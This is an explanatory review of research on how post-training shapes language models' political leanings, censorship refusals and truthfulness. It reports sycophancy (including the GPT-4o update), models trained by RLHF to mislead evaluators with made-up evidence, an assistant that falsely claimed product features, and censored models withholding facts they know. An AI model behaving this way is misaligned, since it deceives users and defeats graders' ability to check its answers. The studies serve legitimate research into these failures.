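Real training data is rarely as one-sided as these pairs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested the effect of mixing both sides in known proportions. They took questions from American opinion surveys on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They reworded half of the questions 25 times each to use as training data. They then made eleven versions of the data, in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

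The researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT then both in either order. Every stage before the last used an even mix, so the models usually started the last stage without a strong leaning. The researchers then counted how often a model's top answer matched each group's most common answer.

When 60% of the answers in the SFT data were Democratic, Llama 3.1 8B sided with Democrats on 72% of the questions where it matched either group. Liu and colleagues call the difference between these percentages amplification, which is 12 points here. The table averages amplification over the uneven mixtures, excluding the completely one-sided ones. The average can't exceed 25 points, because a model can't side with a group more than 100% of the time.

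| Training sequence | Average amplification (points) | Range across models and groups |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15 | 13 to 17 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17 | 14 to 18 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9 | 1 to 15 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 13 | −6 to 18 |

The effect persisted when the researchers used different random seeds, updated all the model's parameters instead of a small added set, or started from instruction-tuned models. It also persisted after SFT on five times as many exam questions as opinion examples. The models moved in the same direction on survey questions that the training data had not covered, but usually by less than expected from the mixture.

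### How much of the amplification is real?

Part of the amplification comes from counting only the top answer. If a model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, matching its training data, its top answer is always Democratic, so it scores 100%. Models trained by SFT on an even mix spread their probability widely over the options, so the data apparently mixed both groups' answers within each question.

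When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, amplification shrank for all five sequences, most for SFT, but stayed positive on average. Even this check can overstate amplification, because it measures whether a model is closer to one group's survey responses than to the other's. Suppose Democrats split 55–45 on a question and Republicans 45–55. A model that gives the Democratic answer 60% of the time would count as fully Democratic, even if it had only copied a 60–40 mix in its training data.

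The top answer may matter more to users than the probabilities behind it, because a chatbot that always gives its most likely answer will present a 60% view as if it were the only one. But the evidence that SFT itself exaggerates the majority view is weaker than the headline figures suggest. For DPO, the second calculation gives an independent reason to expect this exaggeration.

The models also partly learned to favour higher or lower numbers, which in these surveys often stand for stronger or weaker agreement. When the researchers listed the options in reverse order, the leaning reversed too in most cases. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the leaning, much more after preference tuning than after SFT alone. Some of the apparent spread to new questions may therefore be a preference for certain numbers.

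### Why reasoning and GRPO amplify less

In a second set of runs, the models learned to reason before answering. GPT-5.4 wrote a short first-person argument for each group's answer, and the researchers added these arguments to the SFT and DPO data. The models then sided with a group roughly in proportion to that group's share of the data, so they picked up the leaning without exaggerating it. This may be because a model's reasoning commits it to one side before it answers, and that side varies from question to question, while a model that answers directly would choose the slight favourite every time.

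GRPO probably has a weaker effect because it learns by comparing the model's own answers to a prompt, eight at a time in these runs. If all eight choose the same option, their rewards barely differ and the model learns little about which option to choose. Running DPO first makes this more likely because it leaves models very confident, even after training on a balanced mix, so their answers vary little.

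On this account, GRPO's amplification was lower because it changed the model less, not because it represents opinions more fairly. Liu and colleagues set its penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, so with enough training and enough variety it should eventually favour the majority completely. Changing the model less is also a disadvantage when a developer wants to remove a leaning.

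### Undoing a leaning

Liu and colleagues next tried to reverse leanings they had created. They trained eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B by SFT on the different mixtures, and the resulting models sided with Democrats between 0% and 99% of the time. They then trained each model further and recorded which mixture in the last stage, if any, brought it back to an even split.

A second round of SFT worked in every case, with a mixture between 40% and 60%. SFT trains the model to imitate its examples, so a roughly even mix moves it towards an even split from any starting point.

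DPO on an even mix barely changed the models' stances, as the formula predicts. If annotators choose each side equally often, neither side earns a higher reward, and the starting odds stay the same. Removing a leaning therefore takes data that leans the other way. A model that had first learned only Republican answers came close to an even split when 70% of the DPO pairs favoured Democratic answers.

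GRPO sometimes failed completely. After SFT on only Republican answers, the model still sided mostly with Republicans even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic answers, probably because it almost never wrote a Democratic answer that GRPO could reward. After SFT on only Democratic answers, GRPO could bring the model to a rough balance but no further.

Sequences with both DPO and GRPO were the least reliable. When DPO came before GRPO, four of the eleven Llama models, five of the eleven Qwen models and eight of the eleven OLMo models could not reach an even split with any mixture in the last stage. With the order reversed, three Llama models, seven Qwen models and no OLMo models failed. After a single stage of DPO or GRPO, at most two of the eleven models failed in each of the three groups.

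Models with similar final leanings also differed in how easily a prompt could change their answers. The researchers told the models to disregard the instructions and give the other group's answer. Among models that sided with Democrats after two stages, this prompt changed 39% of the relevant answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, but only 14% if that stage had already made it lean Democratic. When the last stage had reversed an earlier leaning, halving that stage's changes to the parameters often brought the earlier leaning back, which suggests that the last stage had partly hidden it.

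Developers can therefore prevent a leaning most easily during the first SFT stage. Adding balanced preference data later may not correct it, even if every pair is fair.

### Passing a leaning to another model

Developers often train small models on answers written by larger ones. Liu and colleagues tested whether a leaning could spread this way when the answers had nothing to do with opinions. The teacher models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B with opposite leanings. Each answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, a test of academic knowledge or a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained three smaller student models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, on those answers alone.

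The students' leanings moved slightly in their teachers' direction. On questions from the opinion training set, the opposed teachers differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points in how often they sided with the first group. Their students differed by 5.6 points for OLMo, 3.6 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. The gaps on other opinion questions were similar, at 1.0 to 3.8 points.

Teachers' preferences for particular option numbers may explain part of this. On the common-sense test, whose options were numbered, some teachers chose option 1 for 13% of the questions and others for 95%. But the leaning also passed to students through the academic test, which used letters, and through the mathematics problems, where the teachers wrote out full solutions. The effect is too small to make a student noticeably partisan in one step, but it means that removing political questions from a teacher's answers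 may not remove all of its leaning.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* similarly reports that removing SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The paper studied traits such as negative emotion and confusion about the date in Gemini, a commercial model, but not political leanings.

### An early result: more agreement with both sides

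People have worried that preference tuning shifts a model's politics since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* describes the study in detail. The researchers had a language model write many statements that people with a given outlook would accept or reject, and human reviewers checked a sample. The researchers then tested models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters at different points in RLHF.

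RLHF made the models more likely to endorse both liberal and conservative statements. The increase was larger for liberal statements, so the net shift was to the left. The models also became more willing to endorse both Christian and atheist statements.

A general tendency to say yes would raise agreement with both sides, so the net shift is more informative than either increase alone. Perez and colleagues suspected sycophancy, since a sycophantic model would agree with both liberals and conservatives. When they introduced the user as a liberal or a conservative, the larger models tended to give the answer that user would like. But this tendency depended mostly on model size, and RLHF made little difference.

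Astral Codex Ten suggests that the net shift may have another explanation, in which training a model to be helpful teaches it to answer as a nice, helpful person would, with the politics and religion stereotypical of such a person. The study didn't test this. Its RLHF rewarded helpfulness but left out the harmlessness training that assistants usually receive, so its results may not apply even to other models of the time. The increase in one-sided answers is the opposite of what Bhatia and colleagues found with WildChat, where the example answers were mostly refusals or balanced discussions.

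### Do these results apply to commercial models?

The controlled experiments used open models with at most 8 billion parameters and either general-purpose public datasets or artificial ones. Commercial developers use much more data, more stages, and examples written specifically for political questions. The basic mechanisms should still apply, because imitation and preference comparisons work the same way in a large model. But the size of each effect and which stage matters most could be quite different.

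The best evidence about a commercial model's stages comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The researchers applied only SFT, with Gemini's usual data, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models. The SFT-only and released models behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals, a coding task that allowed cheating, and 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers had expected later stages, such as reinforcement learning, to matter more. They limit the claim to Gemini and say it may not hold for future versions. The study supports the idea that SFT sets a model's character, but it didn't measure stances on contested questions, so it doesn't show whether SFT also sets a model's politics.

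Results from one open model may not apply to another. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models whether political claims were true and varied the job of the person who posted them. The base version of OLMo 2 32B was slightly more inclined to believe a line cook than a company vice-president. After SFT, it was slightly more inclined to doubt the cook. The change was less than one percentage point, but it reappeared with new sets of claims.

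The training recipe seems to have made OLMo 2 more suspicious. Tülu 3 70B, which shares much of its post-training data with OLMo 2, changed in the same way. Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B did not, although it starts from the same base model as Tülu 3. Models from Alibaba and Mistral showed no reliable change either.

In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki ran the test on seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None doubted posters with lower-status jobs more than other posters, and one, Claude Haiku 4.5, doubted them slightly less. Predicting from an audit of OLMo 2 alone would have given the wrong result for all seven. The researchers can't tell which stage of training caused the difference, because the companies don't release their base models.

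## Does preference tuning remove a leaning or only keep it out of the answers?

Preference tuning seems mostly to keep a leaning out of the answers rather than remove it, though the evidence is weaker for political leanings than for refusals. A tuned model that lists arguments for and against abortion rights may have lost its leaning towards one side, or it may have learned to answer without showing it. In the second case, the leaning could reappear in its answers when an unusual prompt, another language or more training disrupts that habit.

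### One model before and after tuning

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the tuned version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Meta tuned the Instruct version in several rounds with SFT, rejection sampling (which keeps only the best of several answers for training) and DPO.

Tam measured partisanship with a linear probe, the kind of tool that other researchers use to look for truth directions. The probe comes from a companion paper, Tam's *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). Its training data was 190,491 tweets by sitting members of the US Congress, each labelled with the author's party. The probe's weights, w, are the ones that best separate the two parties using h, the list of numbers that represents a tweet at layer 18 of the tuned model's 32 layers. The partisan score of a text is

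score = h · w

A positive score means the probe places a tweet on the Republican side. Given one random tweet from each party, the probe scores the Republican's tweet higher about 93.5% of the time. Republican tweets average 0.080 and Democratic tweets average −0.086.

Tam then gave both versions 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be", "The Vietnam War was" and "The best way to cook a steak is", and calculated the score of each.

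| Partisan scores of the 84 prompts | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

Tuning also changed the completions. The base version continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" and "The ACLU fights for" as if the conservative think tank and the civil liberties group were writing. The base version called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" but said Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". The tuned version described both organizations from the outside, in numbered lists. It called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and set out arguments on each side. On steak, the two versions gave similar advice and scored almost the same.

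Tam used a sparse autoencoder to look for political content inside the model. This second network breaks h down into 64 features chosen from a dictionary of 32,768. For each of the most partisan features, Tam read the thirty tweets that activated it most strongly, and labelled five features as political. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration and another to progressive advocacy. On the 84 prompts, these five features were occasionally active in the base version and never in the tuned one.

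Tam also pushed h along two of these features while the models were writing. When pushed along the anti-Biden feature, the base version called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned version kept describing what the programmes are for. Tam concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its causal connection to the output.

### What the comparison leaves open

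The probe was trained on the tuned version, so it may not measure partisanship in the base version. Tam acknowledges this and says the base version's scores should not be read as partisan positions. The Heritage Foundation prompt scored 1.253, about twelve standard deviations above the average Republican tweet and far outside the range where Tam had checked the probe. That prompt accounts for more than a quarter of the base version's variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 0.20, so the fall to 0.07 after tuning would still be large. But a smaller spread along one direction doesn't necessarily mean less partisanship.

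The score also reflects style. The tuned version's mean of 0.169 is twice that of Republican tweets, yet Tam found nothing right-leaning in its answers. About 68% of that mean is a constant set by where the average congressional tweet falls on the scale. Another 24% comes from the features, mostly one that responds to numbered points, cited statistics and formal language, which Republicans used more often in these tweets. If the tuned version prepares the same kind of formal answer to every political prompt, its scores will be similar whether or not its leaning has changed. Tam doesn't report whether the tuned version received the prompts in its chat format. If it did, every prompt ended with the same tokens, which would also make the scores more alike.

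The claim that tuning cuts the causal connection conflicts with the companion paper, in which Tam changed the tuned version's stances by pushing its h along the whole probe direction. It wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective" when pushed to the left, and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right, attributing the words to a Republican congressman in a quotation that Tam could not trace. A push along the whole direction moves the score about eight times as far as an equally strong push along the anti-Biden feature. The tuned version may therefore just need a harder push to change its stances.

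Tam also notes that each push changed the partisan score by the same amount in both versions, and takes this as a sign that the structure is intact. But this would happen in any model, because adding a fixed list of numbers to h always changes h · w by a fixed amount.

One direction doesn't contain all of a model's partisan content. When Tam removed the probe direction entirely, the tuned version still described Medicare for All as a step back for patients and doctors. The hand-made labels are also imprecise, since a feature Tam labelled as social justice advocacy was active in the base version on prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car. Tam doesn't describe a procedure for judging the 84 answers neutral, and the study covers only one small model.

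A more basic problem with using a party probe to find a leaning is that telling a Republican tweet from a Democratic one takes knowledge of politics, which even a perfectly even-handed model would need to describe both parties. The base version's completions also took whichever side the opening suggested, rather than consistently favoring one. Tam's results are good evidence that tuning stopped the model from adopting partisan voices, but they don't show whether it has a consistent leaning.

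### When the model has to choose

Forced-choice questions test for a leaning more directly. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested base and tuned versions of three models on policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. The models could only support or oppose each policy. The researchers placed the answers on a scale derived from voters' answers, on which strong Democrats averaged −3.06 for the 2022 questions.

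All three tuned versions scored around −2.75 on those questions, close to the score of strong Democrats. Tuning moved Qwen 2.5 7B left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0. Llama moved least because its base version was already at −1.73. On the 2024 questions, tuning also moved all three left, by 1.6 to 3.0 points.

One Llama 3.1 model gives balanced answers to open prompts, while a larger one from the same family sides with strong Democrats when it has to choose. Tam suggests that the leftward lean in such tests may be an artefact of their format, because they force a choice from models that would otherwise present both sides. The format explains why a model takes a side, but not why it usually takes the same side.

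These results suggest that a model can have a leaning and still answer in a balanced style. They don't show that the leaning survived from pretraining. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning created or greatly strengthened it, because the base versions gave a fairly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. Some of that evenness may come from inconsistent answering, as with earlier tests of base models.

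### Does tuning only change the surface?

Tam's conclusion is a political version of the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (2023), the idea that models get their knowledge from pretraining and learn little more than a format from tuning. If the hypothesis is right, tuning should need only a small set of examples, and the *LIMA* researchers tuned a model on just 1,000.

Later work supports this for style and refusals but not for reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), models stopped making most style and format errors after about 100 examples, but their reasoning on mathematics and multi-step questions kept improving with more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated the surface-level part of what tuning teaches and gave only that part to base models. This was enough for safety and avoiding toxic language,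 but the models still did worse than fully tuned ones on school mathematics and TruthfulQA.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters rely on three kinds of evidence: that tuning needs little data, that it needs to change few parameters, and that prompts alone can sometimes replace it. Critics take the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving almost immediately. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. This approach could be applied to leanings by asking how much added information it takes to bring one back.

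Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied the same pair of models as Tam and ran a check that Tam's study lacks by training separate probes on the base and tuned versions and then swapping them. They used simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, to find truth directions. The base version's probe classified the tuned version's representations about as well as the tuned version's own probe did, with differences of less than 4 percentage points on all six test sets. The two versions also stored facts in nearly identical places.

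Tuning preserved how the model represents simple truths but substantially changed how it represents refusal. When Du and colleagues added the tuned version's own refusal direction to its activations, that version refused all 100 harmless requests. When they added the base version's refusal direction instead, it refused only 8%. Tuning also added new representations of facts. The tuned version could nearly always use the base version's representations of facts, but the base version often couldn't use the tuned version's.

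Du and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that DPO made a model less toxic by teaching it to bypass the internal vectors that promote toxic text, without removing them. Nobody has yet swapped probes for political stances in this way, so it isn't known whether those stances behave more like truth or like refusal.

### Political refusals in Chinese models

Models from Chinese developers are a second case, because on some subjects researchers can compare a model's answers with facts it has shown it can state. Chinese rules require developers to restrict politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, sometimes in 100 or more separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM)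 and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%.

One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models.

These figures alone don't show whether the models withheld knowledge or lacked it. Decades of censorship have kept some events out of Chinese web text, so a model may never have learned about them. But missing knowledge doesn't fully explain two of Pan and Xu's findings. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, and the language of the question mattered less than where the model came from. They present their study as observational and don't claim that regulation caused the gap.

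*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of withheld knowledge. The researchers tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts that they had taken from repeated answers by GPT-4.1 mini and checked with a second model.

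The Qwen3 models often gave false answers but sometimes answered the same question correctly, so they had at least some of the relevant information. When the researchers asked them to judge whether their own answers were true, they did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Several techniques for encouraging honesty drew out more correct facts, including from DeepSeek-R1 and a much larger Qwen model, but none eliminated the false answers.

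The results show that a model can repeatedly give a false answer to a question it can answer correctly, but they don't show which stage of training made the false answers more common. The models' pretraining text probably contained both the Chinese government's account and its critics' accounts, and a model that has learned both can repeat either. The 90 questions are also not a fair sample of questions about Chinese politics. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 and kept those that Qwen3 answered least accurately, favoring ones it sometimes got right.

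### Retraining DeepSeek-R1 to answer

Because DeepSeek published the parameters of its reasoning model, R1, outsiders could study its refusals and try to train them away. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 answered 97% of them with a stock reply praising China or restating its government's position, and refused the rest outright. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Its training therefore suppressed these subjects less consistently in some languages than in others.

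DeepSeek had also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. These models censored at most 0.3% of the same prompts. The researchers had chosen the prompts because R1 censored them, which favours the smaller models, but selection can't explain such a large gap. The smaller models had learned R1's way of reasoning almost without its political refusals.

Adding such refusals takes little training. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores changed little. It also gave censored answers on other sensitive Chinese topics.

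In 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to stop censoring, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. Perplexity reports in the model card, *R1 1776*, that the retrained model no longer censors and performs as well as the original on reasoning tests. Naseh and colleagues tested it on their 10,030 prompts and found no censored answers.

The retrained version of R1 answered more questions than the original, but it was not more accurate. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer nearly all of the prompts, then asked two OpenAI models which version's answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answer 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5% of the time. In one case, the retrained version wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, while the original got his history right. The two language models only compared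 pairs of answers, so the results don't give an error rate for either version. They do suggest that the original R1 had stored much of the information it left out of its answers, and that retraining mainly got the model to answer.

The retraining may not have removed the refusals completely either. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's model. It resisted censorship at full precision, but they again found refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in a copy whose parameters had been rounded to 8 bits, a common way to save memory. Rounding adds no information about Chinese politics, so if it brings a refusal back, the tendency was probably still in the parameters and retraining had only just outweighed it.

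### What "removed" would have to mean

Removing a leaning would have to mean that nothing in the model favours one side. The model would show no consistent leaning in any wording or language, whether it was free to qualify its answers or forced to choose, and small changes with no political content would not bring the leaning back. It would still need to recognize partisan text and know each side's arguments in order to describe a dispute fairly.

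Neutral answers to ordinary prompts therefore can't show that tuning removed a leaning, and neither can a probe for party. A better test would compare the tuned model with a similar one that never had the leaning, such as a small model trained from scratch on balanced text. Researchers would briefly train one copy of each model on left-leaning examples and another copy on right-leaning ones. Suppose the tuned model needed 50 examples to return to its old side and 500 to move equally far the other way, while the comparison model moved as easily in either direction. The tuned model would still have the leaning, even if its answers had looked balanced before the extra training. Rounding the parameters of both models would be a second check.

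Liu and colleagues did something similar when they halved the changes made by the last stage of training and found that earlier leanings often returned. But they had created those leanings themselves through fine-tuning. Nobody has yet reported the full comparison for a leaning a model acquired in pretraining.

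## Does preference tuning make answers more truthful or less?

Preference tuning makes answers more truthful when the graders that judge them during training, such as annotators and reward models, can recognize a mistake and mark it down. It makes answers less truthful when graders can't check them or give more weight to something other than truth, such as whether the answer agrees with the user.

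### When graders reward the truth

Annotators reward truth to some extent. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They used these features to predict which answer the annotator had chosen. Other things being equal, annotators tended to choose the more truthful answer. They also tended to choose the answer that matched the user's views, and this was consistently among the best predictors. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%.

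Reward models have learned a similar mixture. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on roughly 60–70% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample reduced agreement with the false belief.

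Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test, using the reward model behind Claude 2 to choose the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen answers agreed less often with a user's wrong guess and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. As Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning went on, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and tailored its feedback on arguments more closely to what the user seemed to like.

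More recent studies compare the same model before and after each training stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) asked three open models 500 school mathematics questions and 500 medical questions, then rebutted their answers with increasing force. The table shows how often each version switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final version |
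|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference tuning made two of the models better at keeping a correct answer under pressure and one slightly worse, but all three final versions still gave up correct answers very often. The figures for the base models are less reliable because these models often produce malformed answers in conversation. SmolLM3 ended up better than its base version, but it had done better still at an intermediate stage of training, when it gave up correct answers 24.5% of the time. SFT then more than doubled that rate. The test doesn't measure how often a model answers correctly when nobody objects.

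Tuning can also teach a model to express uncertainty, provided graders prefer "I don't know" to a confident mistake. Reinforcement learning seems better suited to this than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate written examples. Someone writing an SFT example can't see which facts the model has stored, so the example may teach it to answer a question even when it hasn't learned the answer. Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO score the model's own answers, so they can penalize it on the questions it gets wrong.

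### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they appear to want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested in 2023, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

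To see whether graders reward agreement with users' mistakes, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with each one to answers that corrected it. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain why they sometimes chose the agreeing answer. They probably couldn't tell which answer was right.

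Shapira and colleagues worked out when such preferences lead to more sycophancy after tuning. In the notation used earlier, where a smaller β means stronger tuning, their result for a single prompt amounts to

odds of agreeing after tuning = odds before × [average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers] / [average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers]

Both averages are over the starting model's own answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers. Every correction scores 1. Nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is charming enough to score 3. Corrections therefore average 1, and agreeing answers average 0.3. With weaker tuning (β = 2), agreement falls to 17%. With stronger tuning (β = 0.5), it rises to 58%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare answers with very high scores. A reward model that scores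 corrections higher on average can therefore still make a model sycophantic if the tuning is strong enough.

The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agreed with the false belief 0.1% of the time, the same tuning at β = 0.5 would raise that to only 0.6%. When a model already answers correctly almost every time, the reward has few false answers to amplify.

On the 30–40% of prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average, choosing from a larger sample of answers made agreement more common, as the theory predicts. A model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it started from. The researchers had instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers, so the reward gap they measured may differ from the gap among answers a model would write without those instructions.

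The best-known failure in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

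OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. User ratings had helped make the model sycophantic, and OpenAI relied on much the same kind of evidence from the user trial when it approved the update.

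Ratings from users may be especially prone to this bias, because the person judging the answer is the one who holds the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on judgements from independent annotators, but they have not tested this.

Preference tuning is probably not the only source of sycophancy, or even the main one in some models. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on each of their three models, and preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After SFT, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they would after preference tuning. One test measures how often a model sides with a user who has described their own opinions, so a model that ignored the user would score about 50%. Tülu 3 scored 72% as a base model, 85% after SFT and 92% after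 DPO. OLMo 3's largest rise on this test, nearly 12 points, came in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

These results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Larger models that had been through preference tuning wrote much of the SFT data, so sycophancy could have entered through their example answers. Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activations that is linked to sycophancy, and the chosen answers in the preference data lay further along it, on average, than the rejected ones. But SFT used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference tuning, and the datasets furthest along this direction were all SFT datasets.

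Replacing human graders with a language model doesn't automatically make answers more truthful. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) picked 20 values from the catalogue that Huang and colleagues had compiled from Claude's conversations. They chose values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. Nobody had asked for sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

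The researchers then trained a small Llama model with GRPO under these instructions. On average, the model agreed when it should have objected 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under instructions that rewarded the opposite of each value. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. The effect was small, and the researchers chose the values to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

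Sycophancy also depends on the information a model has about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

### Convincing answers that graders cannot check

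Even a grader who wants the truth may reward the more persuasive of two answers. An early experiment on this is now in doubt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer. After tuning, the share of answers they approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although the model was barely more accurate. They accepted 70% of its wrong answers, up from 47%. Some of its arguments contained selectively quoted or made-up evidence.

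In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code from Wen's study and found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they could not reproduce the original effect. They accept that tuning on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but Wen's figures are not good evidence of how strong the effect is in normal training.

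Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a larger effect in a simulated shop where an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant has a table of features. The researchers varied the table's entry for the cheapest product on the feature the customer wanted. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

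| What the assistant's table says | Claimed the product has the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Across the three conditions, which were equally common, the share of answers that matched the assistant's information fell from 71% to 44%. A customer who hears good news is satisfied at the time and can't check it until later, so good news gets a higher reward whether or not it is true.

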